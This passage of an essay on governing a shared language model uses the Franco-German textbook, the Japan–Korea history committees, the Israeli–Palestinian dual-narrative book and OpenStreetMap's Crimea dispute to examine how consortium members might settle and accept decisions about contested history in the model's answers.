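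This would protect a small member much better than a vote. If B's three delegates point out that the draft answer leaves out the expulsion, A's 40 can't get past the objection by repeating that they like the draft. It would also protect a minority that gets tired and says "do what you want". Resnick calls this capitulation, and the chair still has to make sure that the group answers the objection. He also rejects deals in which two sides drop their objections to each other's proposals, since both problems then remain. A and B might regret losing that option, because countries usually settle such matters by trading concessions.

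Resnick concedes that the IETF often falls short of these principles and lets the majority win, and that the method becomes extremely difficult when large factions want opposite things. The island creates a further problem because no test can settle a disagreement about values, whereas a chair can judge whether a protocol will congest a network by testing it or asking other engineers. A chair who decides that the group has "addressed" B's objection may just be agreeing with A.

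Rough consensus is therefore most useful for the parts of the dispute that evidence can settle, such as whether the draft misquotes the treaty or omits a documented event. For the other parts, the chair can check that somebody has answered B in writing, but will need another rule for choosing between the answers. IETF groups have sometimes flipped a coin to decide which of two proposals to discuss first. A and B could flip a coin to decide whose claim the model mentions first, if they have already agreed that it will mention both.

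## When the losing side accepts the result

A coin toss can settle whose claim the model mentions first, but the country that loses may still disown the model. A member accepts a decision if it keeps using the model and contributing to it, even while saying the decision was wrong.

The model projects have published nothing about a member that lost an argument about history and then had to decide whether to stay. Four older attempts by rivals to produce a shared account offer better evidence. Three concern the teaching of history, and the fourth is a map.

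### One textbook for France and Germany

In January 2003, 500 French and German pupils met in Berlin for the 40th anniversary of the Élysée Treaty, the friendship treaty between their countries. They asked for a history textbook with the same content in both. Five historians from each country wrote the first volume, according to *Histoire/Geschichte (2006)* (2018), a fact sheet from EuroClio, a European association of history teachers.

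France's education ministry and all 16 German states then had to agree on the content. One of the book's makers compared this to doing the splits, the Duitsland Instituut reports. Needing the consent of all 17 could easily have stopped the book, but these authorities weren't deciding independently. The premiers of the German states had confirmed the project in June 2003, three years before the first volume came out (dates from Café pédagogique's *Dossier spécial*). The authors also started from a common specification that covered all 17 curricula, and a committee of scholars from both countries worked out compromises, according to France-Blog's *La présentation du 2e tome du manuel d’histoire franco-allemand en Sorbonne*.

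The result was three volumes, published between 2006 and 2011. They mostly cover general European and world history rather than relations between France and Germany, which left less to disagree about. France and the German states officially approved the series. Stöber, writing from the perspective of Germany's main institute for textbook research, concludes that the project succeeded only because of strong political support.

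Teachers' acceptance is harder to judge. *Einleitung*, by Defrance, Marcowitz and Pfeil, puts sales of the first volume at 80,000 copies in about two years. But the German education site Lernen aus der Geschichte (2009) warned that sales don't show whether classes used the book as their main textbook. It also reported that Germany's education ministers still objected that the book didn't fit the states' curricula.

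### Two views in one report: Japan and South Korea

Japan ruled Korea from 1910 to 1945. In 2001, after a quarrel over a nationalistic textbook that Japan's education ministry had approved, the two governments agreed to have historians study the past together. JCIE's *Korea-Japan Joint Committee for Promoting History Studies* describes an earlier committee, with three members appointed by each government, that had only looked for ways to encourage such research.

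The first group's 1,900-page report came out in June 2005. The Japan Times (2005) reported that it printed each side's views separately because the members found it "impossible" to map out a collective view. When the leaders of Japan and South Korea met that month, they spent more than an hour and a half on textbook accounts of the occupation. South Korea's president said afterwards that "in some areas there was understanding, but there was no agreement" (Los Angeles Times, *South Korea, Japan Remain at Odds on Past*).

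A second group worked from June 2007 to March 2010, with 17 scholars from each country divided among four subcommittees, one of them on textbooks (History News Network, *Japan, S. Korea researchers at odds over forced labor, 'comfort women'*). A vote along national lines would have tied, so the group depended on consensus. The Japanese historians agreed to drop a theory that Japan had occupied ancient Korean kingdoms (Jung, 2010, *Japan Retracts Claims on Occupation of Ancient Korean Kingdoms*). But the 2,200-page report again recorded disagreement on the annexation of Korea, forced labour and the "comfort women", whom the Japanese military used as sex slaves.

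The governments had commissioned this work, but neither report led to a common textbook. Scholars were still asking for one in The Korea Times' *Experts call for Korea, Japan to co-write history textbooks*. The discussions didn't end the quarrel over the existing books either. According to The Japan Times (2010), the South Korean members complained that Japanese textbooks had included less and less about the sex slaves since 1996.

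### Two narratives on one page: Israelis and Palestinians

The Peace Research Institute in the Middle East, a joint Israeli and Palestinian organisation, tried a different method. Its directors, Sami Adwan of Bethlehem University and Dan Bar-On of Ben-Gurion University, wanted to "disarm" the teaching of Middle East history, as they put it in *"Learning Each Other's Historical Narrative" in Israeli and Palestinian Schools*. The team had six Palestinian teachers, six Jewish Israeli teachers and six international observers. The American government provided the initial funding, and foundations and other governments contributed later, according to EuroClio's *Learning Each Other's Historical Narrative (2005)* (2019).

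The book prints an Israeli and a Palestinian account of the same events side by side. The events include the Balfour Declaration of 1917, in which Britain promised to support a Jewish national home in Palestine, and the war of 1948. The Georg Eckert Institute's *Learning Each Other's Historical Narrative* (2006) explains that each account was meant to stand on its own, so neither side had to accept the other's version. This format avoided the problem that had stopped the Japanese and Korean historians.

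The governments still rejected the book. In 2010, Israel's education ministry summoned the head of a school in Sderot, a town near Gaza, after finding that the school used it (Index on Censorship, 2010). *Difficult Times for a Visionary Project* (Croitoru, 2010) reports that the ministry told critics it couldn't have banned a book it had never approved.

Reports conflict on whether the Palestinian education ministry allowed the book. The news agency JTA, citing the newspaper Haaretz, reported that the ministry had approved it for two schools near Jericho. The Forward's *Banned Textbook Offers a Lesson in Mideast Politics* later reported that both ministries had banned it. The Palestinian ministry may have reversed its decision, or the first report may have been wrong. Either way, the people from both sides who wrote the book together couldn't get it into ordinary classrooms.

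### Who controls the ground: OpenStreetMap and Crimea

OpenStreetMap is a free map of the world that volunteers edit. In 2013 the foundation that supports it set out its approach to borders in *Information for officials and diplomats of countries with disputed territories*. The map records the borders that are "most widely internationally recognised" and best match the situation on the ground, "generally meaning physical control". Anyone who disagrees may take the data and draw other borders.

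Russia annexed Crimea the following year. The Data Working Group, volunteers who handle disputes and vandalism on the map, placed the peninsula inside the borders of both Russia and Ukraine "in the short-term" and marked it as disputed. They conceded in the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Working Group Minutes/DWG 2014-06-05 Special Crimea* (2014) that this was "not a good long-term solution".

In November 2018 the group decided that the short term had ended. Nine members met, and a majority voted to place Crimea in Russia alone for as long as Russia controlled it. They said they took no position on whether that control was legal. They also agreed to write down, for the first time, how people could appeal their decisions, according to the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Working Group Minutes/DWG 2018 11 15* (2018).

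Ukrainian mappers appealed, arguing that most of the world recognised Crimea as Ukrainian and that the map treated similar territories, such as Abkhazia and Transnistria, differently. They also asked Ukraine's foreign ministry and a leader of the Crimean Tatars for support (OpenStreetMap Ukraine's *The Ukrainian community declares disagreement with the DWG decision* (2018)). Euromaidan Press' *Open Street Map decides to mark Crimea as Russian territory* pointed to the wording of the 2013 policy, whose two tests, recognition and control, produced opposite results in Crimea.

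On 10 December the foundation's board restored the 2014 arrangement. Its secretary announced this in a few lines and promised a fuller statement within weeks (van Exel (2018), in *Board decision on Crimea complaint*). The board had held no extra meeting and passed no formal resolution. Two members had abstained because they also belonged to the Data Working Group (OpenStreetMap Foundation (2018), in *Board/Minutes/2018-12-20*).

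The board took two months to issue its statement. By then an election had replaced two directors, and the new board struggled to agree on the text. Koppenhoefer (2019), in *Board decision on Crimea complaint*, a message to the project's mailing list, called the silence "alarming" and suggested a deadline, after which the working group's decision should apply. The board eventually explained that it considered the earlier arrangement "obviously much more acceptable" to the community as a whole, but also said that it didn't want to weaken the rule about control. A year later, Koppenhoefer quoted this and asked the board to apply the rule after all, in a message that Samu (2020) reproduced in *Crimea situation*.

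According to the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Disputed territories*, OpenStreetMap still includes Crimea in both Russia and Ukraine. It follows the line of control in Kashmir and places the Liancourt Rocks, which Japan also claims, in South Korea.

### What separates acceptance from rejection

| | Who decided | How disagreement was handled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and Germany | Ten historians for the first volume, then 17 education authorities | One text that all had to approve | Official approval and good sales, uncertain classroom use |
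| Japan and South Korea | In the second round, 17 scholars from each country | Consensus where possible, otherwise both views | Two reports, no common textbook |
| Israelis and Palestinians | Six teachers from each side, with observers | Each side's account in full | Israeli ministry rejected it, conflicting reports on the Palestinian one |
| OpenStreetMap | Nine volunteers, then a board | Majority vote, overturned on appeal | Crimea in both countries since 2014 |

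The three textbook projects differ most obviously in whether political reconciliation came first. France and Germany had reconciled, Israelis and Palestinians hadn't, and Japan and South Korea had normal relations but still openly disputed the past. An older Franco-German attempt supports this comparison. In 1935, history teachers from the two countries signed a joint text listing where they agreed and differed, but it never appeared officially in Germany, according to *Le nouveau manuel d’histoire franco-allemand*. The change in politics is the most likely reason a joint project succeeded 70 years later, but Germany in 1935 was also a dictatorship, so lack of reconciliation wasn't the only obstacle.

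Countries can start this work before they have fully reconciled. A West German and Polish commission of historians began in the 1970s, while their governments were still easing relations, and published recommendations for textbooks in 1976. German textbooks then covered more Polish history. Faure, in *The Impact of Textbook Diplomacy*, thinks the recommendations helped because they gave non-specialist authors a text they could safely rely on. China and Japan had no established commission, and Japanese authors became more cautious. All the junior high school textbooks approved in 1997 gave relatively high figures for the victims of the Nanjing massacre, while those of 2005 generally gave no figures. Faure cautions that very little research exists on what such projects achieve.

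The mapping of Crimea shows that a shared product can survive without any reconciliation. But a map requires less of its users than a textbook, because no ministry has to approve it and no teacher has to explain it to a class.

The map also had a rule before the dispute began, and this has proved useful elsewhere. In May 2026 the board discussed complaints about the borders of Cyprus, Georgia and Kuwait. Cyprus's ambassador in London had sent a letter about being on the island when Turkey invaded. *Board/Minutes/2026-05* (Kazazi, 2026) describes the letter as "heartfelt" and records that it doesn't change the policy. Because the rule already existed, the chair could answer the ambassador without judging the invasion. The Japanese and Korean historians had no comparable rule for choosing between accounts, so they had to print both.

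A rule fixed in advance still fails if it contains two tests that can conflict. A consortium could easily make this mistake by telling its model to follow "international law and the situation on the ground", so it should decide in advance which comes first. France and Germany managed with a specification of topics and no known rule for disputed facts, so partners who already want to agree may not need such a rule.

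Publishing reasons had less effect than one might expect. The Data Working Group explained its decision at once, and the Ukrainians rejected it. The board didn't explain its reversal for two months, yet the reversal has lasted for eight years. Judged by participation, process and result, the reversal did badly on process but produced a result most people could accept. Schmidt's warning that a bad process discredits good results didn't come true here, though the delay did make members who cared about consistency trust the board less. When the board closed the subject in February 2019, someone remarked on the lack of complaints, according to the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Board/Minutes/2019-02-20* (2019), but Koppenhoefer had complained just over two weeks earlier.

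The right to record dissent didn't secure official adoption in 1935, for the Japanese and Korean reports, or for the Israeli and Palestinian book. It may also harden each side's national position, a risk Faure notes in passing. But it did keep people working. The Japanese and Korean historians printed their disagreements in the first round, returned for a second, and then settled a question about ancient history. On the map, placing Crimea in both countries records the dispute in the product itself, and this is the version that survived.

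The appeal was decisive for the Ukrainians, who had lost a majority vote and, without a higher body, could only have accepted the result or left. It also helped that the two directors involved in the first decision stood aside. Unlike Wikipedia's arbitrators, who rule only on conduct, the board could change the content. The French and German authorities needed no appeal because each could refuse the book beforehand. The Israeli and Palestinian teachers could not veto their ministries' decisions and had no one to appeal to.

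OpenStreetMap is the only one of the four that also lets the losing side take all the data and leave. An Indian site already uses the data to show borders as India sees them, and mapmakers elsewhere can show different lines to users in different countries. According to a post on OpenStreetMap, India and China legally require maps to follow their own claims. Being able to leave probably makes defeat easier to accept. Yet the Ukrainians appealed instead of leaving, perhaps because a copy of the data would not have changed the map that millions of other people use. Easy exit also has a drawback, as the textbook projects show. Japan and South Korea lost little by failing to agree because each could go back to its own schoolbooks.

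Four cases are too few to separate these causes. The Franco-German book had reconciliation, government support, a veto for every authority and fairly safe topics, and nobody can tell whether it would have succeeded without one of them. OpenStreetMap had an earlier rule, an appeal and free exit, but it also made a different kind of product and didn't need any government's approval. The cases do show that printing both sides is not enough by itself to make the losing side accept the result.

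### What changes when the product is a model

The Israeli and Palestinian book puts each side's account in its own column, so pupils can see whose is whose. A model asked about the island combines the accounts in one paragraph, without attribution unless its developers have trained it to name the source of each claim. Even if B gets a fair hearing in the consortium, its citizens might mistake the answer for A's propaganda because they can't tell which parts came from B.

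Consortium members can't trace a sentence in the model's output to a particular decision. If the model says a disputed island belongs to country A, the cause could be the corpus, the sampling weights, the base model, an example answer or chance, so country B doesn't know which decision to appeal against. On OpenStreetMap, by contrast, anyone who wonders why Crimea lies in two countries can read the minutes from June 2014, and the working group requires a meaningful comment with any edit that changes a place's country.

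A consortium can avoid part of this problem by judging the model's output. Before training, the members could agree on a list of questions about the island in all their languages, and on what an acceptable answer must contain. If the finished model failed the test, B could appeal without having to prove why it failed. A similar case is a West German textbook of 1953, which described the property of deported Poles as having been "freed". British historians on a joint commission criticised the book, and the 1962 edition said that Germany had "ruthlessly deported" the owners. The wording was corrected without anyone needing to know how it had got there. The critics had no territorial claim, which may have made the correction easier to accept.

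OpenStreetMap's board overturned the Crimea decision after 26 days by changing one shared database, and most users of the map eventually received the correction. Nobody can correct a model's released weights that way, so an appeal has to take place before release. The schedule needs room for it, since even a procedure as quick as the board's would take most of a month.

Exit is also less complete, because B can withhold its archive from the next version but cannot remove it from the current one unless the model has removable modules. B's remaining rights may also be unclear. According to the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *OSMF updates/2019-02* (2019), the foundation's advisers were asked in late 2018 whether sharing a neural network trained on OpenStreetMap data would count as sharing a new work or a version of the database. A consortium should answer that question in its contract before any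 library hands over its text.

### A model can explain both accounts

Models could also make defeat much easier to accept than textbooks do. A printed book has room for one or two accounts, at one length and for one kind of reader. A model can report both claims briefly, then explain B's in detail to anyone who asks, give the evidence against it and translate the whole answer into A's language. Even if B loses the argument over the first sentence, users can still get a full account of its claim later in the conversation. The Japanese and Korean historians needed 1,900 pages to set out their differences, and few people will ever read them, but a pupil could ask a model about a single difference.

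Offering B's account on request helps B only if the model knows that account well and users think to ask for it. Many people will read only the first answer, so the members will still fight over what it says. The consortium would have to test the follow-up answers too, since a model could argue A's case persuasively but present B's as hearsay.

Some governments may also dislike that a fair model presents the other side's account. According to JTA, Israel's education minister banned the joint textbook because it presented the Palestinian narrative. If A's ministry feels the same way about B's account, it has a stronger reason to leave the consortium over a model than over a textbook, because the model can explain that account to every pupil in A, while a textbook only prints it in a second column.
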